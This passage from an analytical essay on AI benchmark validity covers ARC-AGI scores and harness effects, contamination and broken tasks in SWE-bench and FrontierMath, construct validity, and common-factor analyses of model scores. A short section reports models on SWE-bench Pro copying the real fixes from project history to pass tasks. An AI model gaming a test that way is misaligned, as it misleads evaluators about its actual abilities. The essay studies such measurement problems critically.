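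The large models' high scores are also ambiguous. Chollet had tried to choose puzzles that developers could not easily produce in bulk, but a language model can now invent new ones, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. *ARC-AGI-3* describes this process, which could give a model training puzzles so similar to any new one that it hardly has to adapt. ARC Prize believes that leading models received such training, intentionally or not.

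Its evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The test represents each colour as a number, and the instructions don't mention ARC or include a key to the colours. But the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's colours. This strongly suggests that Gemini's training data included ARC data, though it doesn't show how much this raised its score.

*PotARCin* (2026) raises a further doubt about scores on the original puzzles. A model that produces one correct grid may not have learned the puzzle's rule well enough to reuse it in closely related tasks.

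### ARC-AGI-3 and learning without instructions

Chollet proposed in 2019 that a better test would let people and machines interact with each task and would measure how much feedback they needed to master it. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, does something close to this with 135 small video games. ARC Prize keeps 110 of them private and tests commercial models on 55 of those.

The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 squares in 16 colours and can press a few keys or select a square. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to find out by trying. The games are turn-based, so fast reactions don't help. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

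The score depends on how many actions a player needs, compared with a baseline taken from people playing the game for the first time:

$$\text{level score}=\left(\frac{\text{human baseline actions}}{\text{AI's actions}}\right)^2$$

An AI that takes ten times as many actions as the baseline gets 1% for the level instead of 10%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, their weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 15. Suppose an AI matches the baseline on levels one and three, takes twice as many actions on level two and never finishes level four. It scores

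$$\frac{1\times 1+2\times 0.25+3\times 1}{15}=30\%$$

The overall result is the average score across all games, so a result of 30% doesn't mean that the AI won 30% of them. An AI that won every game but took twice the baseline number of actions would score only 25%. Thinking between actions doesn't lower the score, as in Chollet's formula.

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. This doesn't show that most people can finish any given game. Alberto writes in the newsletter essay *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people reliably score above 90%, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

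At the launch, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gave the best language model's score as 0.37%. ARC Prize later adjusted its scoring rule, and the highest launch score became 0.5%. Scores then rose quickly on the standard test:

| Model | Date in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | By July | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
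| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |

A small network had done well here too, in a 2025 preview competition with three hidden games. The winning entry, a convolutional network, scored 12.58%. It learned by reinforcement which actions would change the screen, and it tried those. The preview used different games, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a program could clearly earn some points by exploring a lot with little understanding.

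### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

On the day ARC Prize published Astra's 62.7%, it also published a score of 99.9% for the same model on the same games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the two scores came from different harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model has to write down anything it will need in later turns. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps Astra's private reasoning from one action to the next, and summarises a long history once it no longer fits.

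| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Astra did better in the adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Memory helped more than extra reasoning, and it saved money because the model didn't have to work out the game again at every turn. Astra also did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with low effort. ARC Prize doesn't explain this, but a model without private reasoning may put more of its thinking into the notes that the harness keeps.

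OpenAI had found the same effect in July. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which threw away the model's reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest moves when the history grew too long. With retained reasoning and summaries, the model scored 38.3% and wrote about one-sixth as many tokens.

The 62.7% is the better figure for comparing Astra with other companies' models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though the two scores came from different harnesses. Even a shared harness may suit one company's software better than another's.

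The 99.9% score is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, because human players remember what they were thinking one move ago and nobody would test them without that memory. In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines, and acknowledges that this did not happen.

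By Chollet's measure, which counts experience but not compute, Astra learned these games more efficiently than the human baseline. But if the $18,817 for the best run covered the 55 games, each game cost about $340, roughly 20 times what ARC Prize paid a person who solved one.

### When a harness supplies the skill

A harness can do much more than preserve a model's memory. Researchers at Duke University built one around Claude Opus 4.6 while working on three of the public games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that this harness raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another public game, but left it at 0% on yet another. The researchers' strategy evidently suited some games and not others, so part of the skill came from the researchers. Marcus had made the same complaint about AlphaGo Zero, whose designers he thought had built in more than they admitted.

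In his reply to OpenAI's July result, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that a company offers to all its customers, if testers report the settings and the cost. The Provider Adapter meets this standard, but the Duke harness does not.

Language models playing *Pokémon*, a series of role-playing games that take a person dozens of hours, show why the distinction matters. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet won three of the eight badges a player needs to finish *Pokémon Red*. That May, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the nearly identical *Pokémon Blue*. The independent developer who ran the Gemini project had given the model a map of the places it had visited and separate helpers for finding routes and solving boulder puzzles, and he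 warned viewers not to treat the two runs as a comparison of the models. Gemini's first complete run took 813 hours, during which he kept changing the harness. A second run with the finished harness took about half as long.

OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol has since finished *Pokémon FireRed* with a harness that shows it only the screen image. Such a harness leaves a developer much less room to supply the skill. But *FireRed* came out in 2004, and the model has probably read many guides to it, so finishing the game is better evidence that the model can pursue a long plan than that it can learn something unfamiliar. GPT-5.6 Sol also won a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training data ended. That is better evidence of learning, although the model could still draw on what people had written about the first game.

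### What the scores were taken to show

In its announcement of Astra, OpenAI presents the 99.9% as the ceiling of ARC-AGI-3. That is accurate for the adapter, since no later model could do noticeably better with it, but there was still plenty of room for improvement on the Standard harness. At the end of October 2026, the news site EconoTimes still gave the same two figures. It added that OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, and that the company had reported no result for Astra on GDPval, OpenAI's test of such work.

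ARC Prize calls Astra a step change in what leading models can do, but says "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched the test, it had already said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and the test's 55 short games cover very few of those skills. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

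Developers may again have produced some of the skill by training models on similar games. The test games are private, but companies could study their format from July 2025, when ARC Prize released three games as a preview. The Decoder compared Opus 5's jump on ARC-AGI-3 with its results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, where it improved much less over Opus 4.8. Opus 5 stated the rules of one familiar kind of puzzle before making a move, but scored below the older model on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says this pattern is consistent with training on similar games, though Witness can't show what data Anthropic used. Astra could also have been trained on similar games, but the Witness results don't test this.

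Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that intelligence has no stable definition and that puzzle sets such as ARC are a poor proxy for what people want from a model. They show that models that rank higher on ARC don't reliably rank higher on LMArena, where users vote for the answer they prefer, or on practical tasks such as answering questions and writing code. They propose measuring generality instead, meaning how reliably a model performs across a wide range of tasks.

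The mismatch with LMArena is weak evidence against Chollet, since users may prefer an answer for its style and he never claimed to measure popularity. The mismatch with practical tasks is more of a problem for him, because he expected a good ARC solver to be useful for many other tasks. But his original objection applies to measuring breadth too, since a company can increase a model's breadth by training it on more tasks. Dhar and colleagues could answer that a user who needs those tasks done has no reason to care how the model learned them.

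*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that performance-based definitions of AGI may be so loose that existing systems already qualify, while Chollet's may be so tight that it measures aptitude for one class of puzzle. *On a measure of intelligence* takes a middle position that seems reasonable. It accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all people mean by the word.

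Chollet's own argument about chess is perhaps the best reason for caution about ARC scores. He supported his hopes for ARC by noting that people who do well on similar intelligence tests tend to do well at other mental tasks. People who play chess well also tend to have other abilities, but he had explained why a machine's skill at chess doesn't imply that it has them. The same could be true of ARC, and he admitted in 2019 that he had not established what a high score would predict. ARC Prize can now point to one success, because ARC-AGI-1 scores reflected the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, before these models became widely useful for programming.

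In his report on o3, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI, a test that doesn't depend on any one set of puzzles. AI took more than five years to beat ARC-AGI-1, about 16 months to beat ARC-AGI-2 and, if the adapter counts, less than six months to beat ARC-AGI-3. Such tasks are evidently getting harder to invent, but ARC Prize is already looking for new ones.

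## SWE-bench Verified and what a benchmark score can establish

ARC Prize tries to write puzzles unlike anything a model has practised. Tests of practical work usually start from problems that people have already solved, which makes the tests realistic but also means the answers are likely to be in a model's training data. SWE-bench, long the standard test of whether language models can program, had this weakness from the start.

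### From 2% to 81%

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. The researchers collected about 90,000 changes submitted to 12 popular Python projects and kept the 2,294 that resolved a reported problem, came with new tests and ran without errors.

For each task, a model receives the problem report, which averages 195 words, and the project's code from before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines. It must then edit the code to solve the problem. One task concerns Django, a toolkit for building websites, which searched its database for a user even when nobody had entered a username. Django's programmers fixed this by adding a two-line check.

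The model gets credit only if its code passes every automated test, and it can't see the tests. At least one test fails on the old code and passes once the problem is fixed, and others check that the change hasn't broken anything else.

The best model in 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 that seemed clear and fair as SWE-bench Verified. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the top score on this set rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026.

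Models certainly improved at programming between 2023 and 2026, but the scores from the start and end of that period aren't directly comparable. The Verified set leaves out many badly described tasks, and the test conditions also changed a great deal. Claude 2 couldn't look around the code or run anything. A keyword search chose which files to show it. With room for 27,000 tokens, that search found none of the files that needed editing in almost half the tasks. When Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 the right files, it solved 4.8% of the tasks. In the main test, more than half of its answers weren't in a form that the software could apply to the code.

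Current harnesses let a model search the project, run programs and correct its mistakes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes one that allows 2 million tokens of new input and output per task, while Claude 2 did best with a limit of about 13,000 tokens of input. Part of the rise in scores therefore came from using far more compute on each task, as it did on ARC-AGI.

### What the audits found

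When progress on the Verified set slowed, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly of two kinds:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem report never mentioned.
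- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that models found hard. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the whole set. If nobody could pass those 82, the maximum score would be 83.6%, and the top score of 80.9% would already be close to it. Epoch AI had previously estimated that 5 to 10% of the tasks had errors, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

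Models still pass some of the faulty tasks, which is suspicious. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting called `edit_only`, which the problem report didn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added such a setting in about version 4.1, so the model evidently had some information about the real fix.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about every task, to test whether they could produce details that shouldn't have been in their training data. GPT-5.2 reproduced the Django username fix from a fragment of the problem report. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the exact fix for another task from little more than its identification number. This is strong evidence of contamination in all three models. It doesn't show how much contamination raised their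 scores, because a model trained on an answer might have been able to solve the task without it.

In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues looked for contamination by comparing how models did on tasks from before and after the start of that year. Most models did about equally well on both, but with scores below 5%, there were few successes that memorization could explain. Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, cites a clearer case from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems published on the programming site Codeforces before 5 September 2021, but none of the easy ones published later.

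OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, but withdrew that advice later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the top score on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that about 30% of the tasks were broken. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of the 731 tasks broken, and a separate panel of engineers judged 249 broken. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on LessWrong, describes an independent audit of the whole set that found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

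Errors in a benchmark can raise scores as well as lower them. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. On other broken tasks, a model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, had errors too, even though expert mathematicians wrote and checked it. A May 2026 notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said an AI-assisted review had found apparently fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that by June the new version had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

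Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) said that the new version of FrontierMath showed a significant increase in AI's mathematical abilities. But when a model tested on both versions scores higher on the second, the gain reflects better problems and answers, since the model hasn't changed. The corrections seem to have left the models' ranking much the same, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch AI's announcement.

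FrontierMath also had a conflict of interest. OpenAI paid for its development and has exclusive access to some of the problems. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) points out that OpenAI and Epoch AI kept this arrangement quiet until OpenAI announced o3's impressive score, and that OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Branford and Kraft treat the case as a sign that powerful companies will shape benchmarks to serve their own interests. They cite no evidence that OpenAI broke its promise, but outsiders had no way to check. Branford and Kraft have better evidence against Meta, whose former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said that the company had "fudged" the results for Llama 4 a little by using different models for different benchmarks.

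### How to count a copied answer

Models can also cheat on the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models were copying the programmers' fixes from the project's recorded history. Testers who notice this have to decide how to score those attempts, and their choice can change the result considerably.

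The effect is especially large for a measure like METR's time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks that take a person eight hours. It solves 50 honestly, copies the answer in 20 and fails in 30. Suppose also that its odds of success halve whenever the tasks become twice as long. These numbers are invented:

| Copied answers count as | Success rate at eight hours | Time horizon |
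|---|---|---|
| Successes | 70% | 19 hours |
| Nothing (the tester drops those attempts) | 62.5% | 13 hours |
| Failures | 50% | 8 hours |

In the top row, the odds are 70 to 30 at eight hours, so they become even at 8 × 70/30, or about 19 hours. The same 100 attempts give a horizon more than twice as long under one rule as under another.

None of the three rules for scoring a copied fix is obviously right. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting it as a failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task without copying, which nobody knows. Dropping the attempt may leave an easier or harder set of tasks than the original. It is better to prevent the copying and run the test again. Epoch AI does this on SWE-bench Verified by deleting the part of each project's history that contains the fix.

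### The claims a score invites

Even a clean test supports some conclusions much better than others. A high score on SWE-bench could lead someone to any of these claims:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model solved these tasks | Sound tests, no access to the answers, and a full account of the harness and the compute |
| It has the ability to fix software | Success on new tasks from many kinds of project, however someone words them, and agreement with other tests of the same ability |
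| It will do a programmer's job | Trials in real workplaces that count the time people spend checking and correcting its work |
| It is generally intelligent | Success on a wide range of unlike tasks or, for those who follow Chollet, quick learning of unfamiliar ones |

The audits show that even the claim in the top row can be doubtful. Jo and Wilson (2026) explain in *Position* that inferring an ability from that claim takes a further argument. A score is usually an average, and averaging assumes that every item is equally informative and that mistakes are random. They give the example of the sum 3 + 4 − 1, which requires both addition and subtraction. Suppose one model fails every item that involves subtraction, another makes random mistakes throughout, and both score 50%. Judged by their average scores, the models are equally able, although the first lacks a skill and the second is merely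 unreliable.

Jo and Wilson add that language models' mistakes often aren't random, since rewording a question or changing the surrounding instructions can shift the results systematically. Roig cites GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 study in which adding one irrelevant clause to a mathematics problem cut some models' performance by up to 65%. Current models may be less easily distracted, but testing only one wording of each question can't show whether they are.

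Psychologists judge construct validity partly by how scores on different tests correlate. A test has *convergent validity* if its scores correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability, and *discriminant validity* if they correlate less with scores on tests of different abilities.

Suppose a company publishes a test of planning, and models' scores on it have a correlation of 0.8 with their scores on an established planning test, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. This correlation gives the new test convergent validity. But if the scores correlate just as strongly with scores on a quiz about the capitals of the world, the new test has almost no discriminant validity. It may only be measuring whatever makes a model do well on both the new test and the quiz, such as the model's size.

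### How well benchmarks meet this standard

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how researchers justify their benchmarks. They searched 46,114 papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. They narrowed these to 445 that introduced a language model benchmark, using keywords, then a language model, and finally 29 human experts.

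Of the 445 benchmarks, 78.2% defined what they were trying to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 39.3% relied at least partly on material that was easy to obtain, which can be unrepresentative in unintended ways. For example, the AIME, an American mathematics contest, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on it may therefore be a poor guide to how the model handles awkward numbers.

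Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. For a test with *n* tasks and a score of *p*, the usual 95% margin of error is about

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a score of 80%, the 95% margin of error is plus or minus 3.5 percentage points for the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and 12 points for the 43 hardest problems in FrontierMath. The formula for this margin assumes that the tasks are a random sample from some larger pool, which is seldom true. Comparisons between two models that take the same test are a little more precise, but a lead of one or two points in a company's announcement may still be due to chance.

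The percentages in the review are approximate, because two experts who read the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also records whether researchers gave evidence that their test was valid, and a test can be valid even if they gave none.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge and 39 for aspects of safety such as bias and refusing harmful requests. They dropped four benchmarks because the top models barely stood out from the rest and another four because of problems with answer formats. They then compared how each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks ranked the models.

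Capability benchmarks ranked models similarly, but two with the same label often agreed no more than two with different labels. For example, a reasoning test agreed with a knowledge test about as much as with another reasoning test. Among the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject, so two tests may agree partly because both are multiple-choice.

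BBQ, a well-known test of bias, seems to measure reasoning ability instead. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that just reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ's accuracy scores ranked models more like reasoning tests than like other tests of bias, with a difference in average correlation of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report for a new commercial model.

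The method can find differences between abilities. Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests ranked the models in nearly the opposite order to tests of whether it refuses harmless ones, as one would expect if some models are more cautious than others. But the method's failure to separate reasoning from knowledge doesn't prove that they are the same ability. The openly available models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and with a range that wide, the large models will tend to beat the small ones at almost everything.

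### What a common factor shows

Something similar happens with people. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single general factor, *g*, to explain it. Researchers now apply the same mathematics to language models. In its simplest form,

$$x_{ij}=\lambda_j\,g_i+u_{ij}$$

where *x* is model *i*'s score on benchmark *j*, *g* is the model's standing on the common factor, λ is how strongly the benchmark depends on that factor, and *u* is everything else. With suitably scaled scores, if two benchmarks share nothing except the factor, their correlation is the product of their λs. Two benchmarks with λs of 0.9 would have a correlation of 0.81.

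Language models that score well on one test have a strong tendency to score well on others. In a 2024 study of 591 models and 12 tests, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found an average correlation between tests of 0.73. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found an average of 0.79 among 12 benchmarks on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard in July 2026. That analysis covered the 96 configurations that had a score on every benchmark, where a configuration is a model at a particular reasoning setting. In Zhu's three-factor model, the largest factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared.

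This finding means that a model's results on some benchmarks are a good guide to its results on others. It also gives some support to ranking models on a single scale, as Ho, Denain and colleagues did. But the finding is weaker evidence of a general ability inside each model than it may seem.

Among children aged five to fifteen, vocabulary and running speed rise together because older children do better at both, not because they are one ability. Newer models similarly do better at most things because developers give them more compute, better methods and training on a wider range of tasks. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half the variation in the main factor. After he removed the trend over time, the factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the sample is too small to be sure the fall is real. In an earlier study by Ryan Kearns, adjusting for model size lowered the average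 correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. Some common factor probably remains after these adjustments, though much of what looks like general ability may come from developers improving many skills at once.

The factor also doesn't show whether compute or better methods caused the improvement, because both can raise all the scores together. The number of factors depends on the statistical rule and the selection of tests, and other studies have found three or eight. No analysis can reveal an ability that none of the tests require. If all 12 benchmarks consist of short tasks with definite answers, a model could have a high *g* and still be unable to run a project for a month.

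Zhu's main interest was in four of the benchmarks, including GDPval, that companies use as evidence that a model can do paid work. He asked whether these economic benchmarks measure anything that the others don't, and got different answers from two methods:

- The *structural* test asked whether the four formed a factor of their own after he had removed the effect of release date. They didn't.
- The *predictive* test hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. A plain average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and a description with three factors explained 81%.

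The predictive result suggests that a single number leaves out some real differences between models. But the gain was small, it also appeared for the eight academic benchmarks, and it reversed when Zhu used another family of statistical methods, which fitted the economic scores less well. He concludes that anyone who claims a benchmark is valid should say which kind of test it has passed. That is sensible advice, but both of his tests compare benchmarks only with other benchmarks, so neither can show whether a model with a high GDPval score would be much use in an office.

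### Passing code and useful code

Programming offers a more direct check, since a project's maintainers can judge whether they would accept a model's work. In "Research Update: Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation" (August 2025), METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from open-source projects. The model's code passed the projects' tests about 38% of the time, but reviewers found none of it ready to use as is. The usual problems were missing documentation, too few new tests and untidy code. Anthropic had reported a score of about 62% for the same model on SWE-bench Verified.

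The sample is tiny, and code that needs half an hour of tidying can still save a programmer time. A month earlier, METR had published a randomised trial that tested whether AI tools save developers time. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI tools allowed for some and forbidden for others. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, though afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster.

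Much better models have come out since, so the 19% figure can't be used to predict what such a trial would find today. It also came from experts working on familiar code, who had less to gain from help than a newcomer would. But the trial shows why judging a model's usefulness in a job takes evidence from that job. SWE-bench doesn't measure the time people spend explaining a task to a model, waiting for it and checking the result, which affects whether the model is worth using.

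Roig claims more broadly that rankings on standard benchmarks are poor predictors of practical performance. He ran 35 configurations on routine office tasks, such as searching files and extracting figures from databases, and found that Llama 4 and Qwen 3 models didn't always beat the previous generation. His company, Kamiwaza, has an interest in the result because the tasks come from its own benchmark. He also left out nearly all the leading commercial models. His findings give businesses a reason to try a model on their own work before buying, but they don't show that the standard rankings are useless.

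### What benchmarks are still good for

Flawed benchmarks can still rank models fairly well, because a wrong answer key or an impossible task usually lowers every model's score. The FrontierMath corrections seem to support this. Zhu reports that, in his work on a price index built from benchmark scores, leaving out the benchmarks with signs of contamination barely changed the ranking of the models but substantially changed the estimated rate of progress. Contamination would distort the ranking more if one developer's models had seen many more of the answers than another's.

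Benchmarks can also refute claims that something is impossible, which takes much less evidence than showing that a model can do a job. A score of 80.9% counts against the claim that language models will never manage more than the simplest repairs to a large program, which a sceptic could have made in 2023 by pointing to Claude 2's 1.96%. Even if all 82 faulty tasks counted as undeserved successes, a model with that score would have solved about 77% of the remaining 418. Contamination surely helped with some of those, but the projects were already public when Claude 2 failed at nearly all its tasks, so access to the code can't by itself explain the difference.

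Trends are harder to interpret, because the analyst has to keep the test, the harness and the amount of compute the same or adjust for changes in them. When Epoch AI upgraded its SWE-bench harness and limits in February 2026, existing models scored significantly higher. A graph combining old and new results would have shown apparent progress that came from the upgrade.

The upgrade also shows that the earlier scores had been too low. A model can score below its ability because it lacked a tool or enough tokens, or because it gave a right answer in the wrong format. People who doubt AI's abilities often check high scores for contamination but accept low ones without question. Differences in instructions may also affect results. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with those of HELM, an established evaluation project, on the 14 benchmarks they could check. The average correlation was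 0.74 on ten of them but only 0.25 on the other four. The likely cause of the mismatch was that HELM's instructions included worked examples and theirs didn't.

A failure is good evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the task is sound and someone has seriously tried to get the model's best performance. This matters to companies that use tests to decide whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* argues for examining the tests themselves partly because of the risk of underestimating a model's abilities as well as overestimating them.
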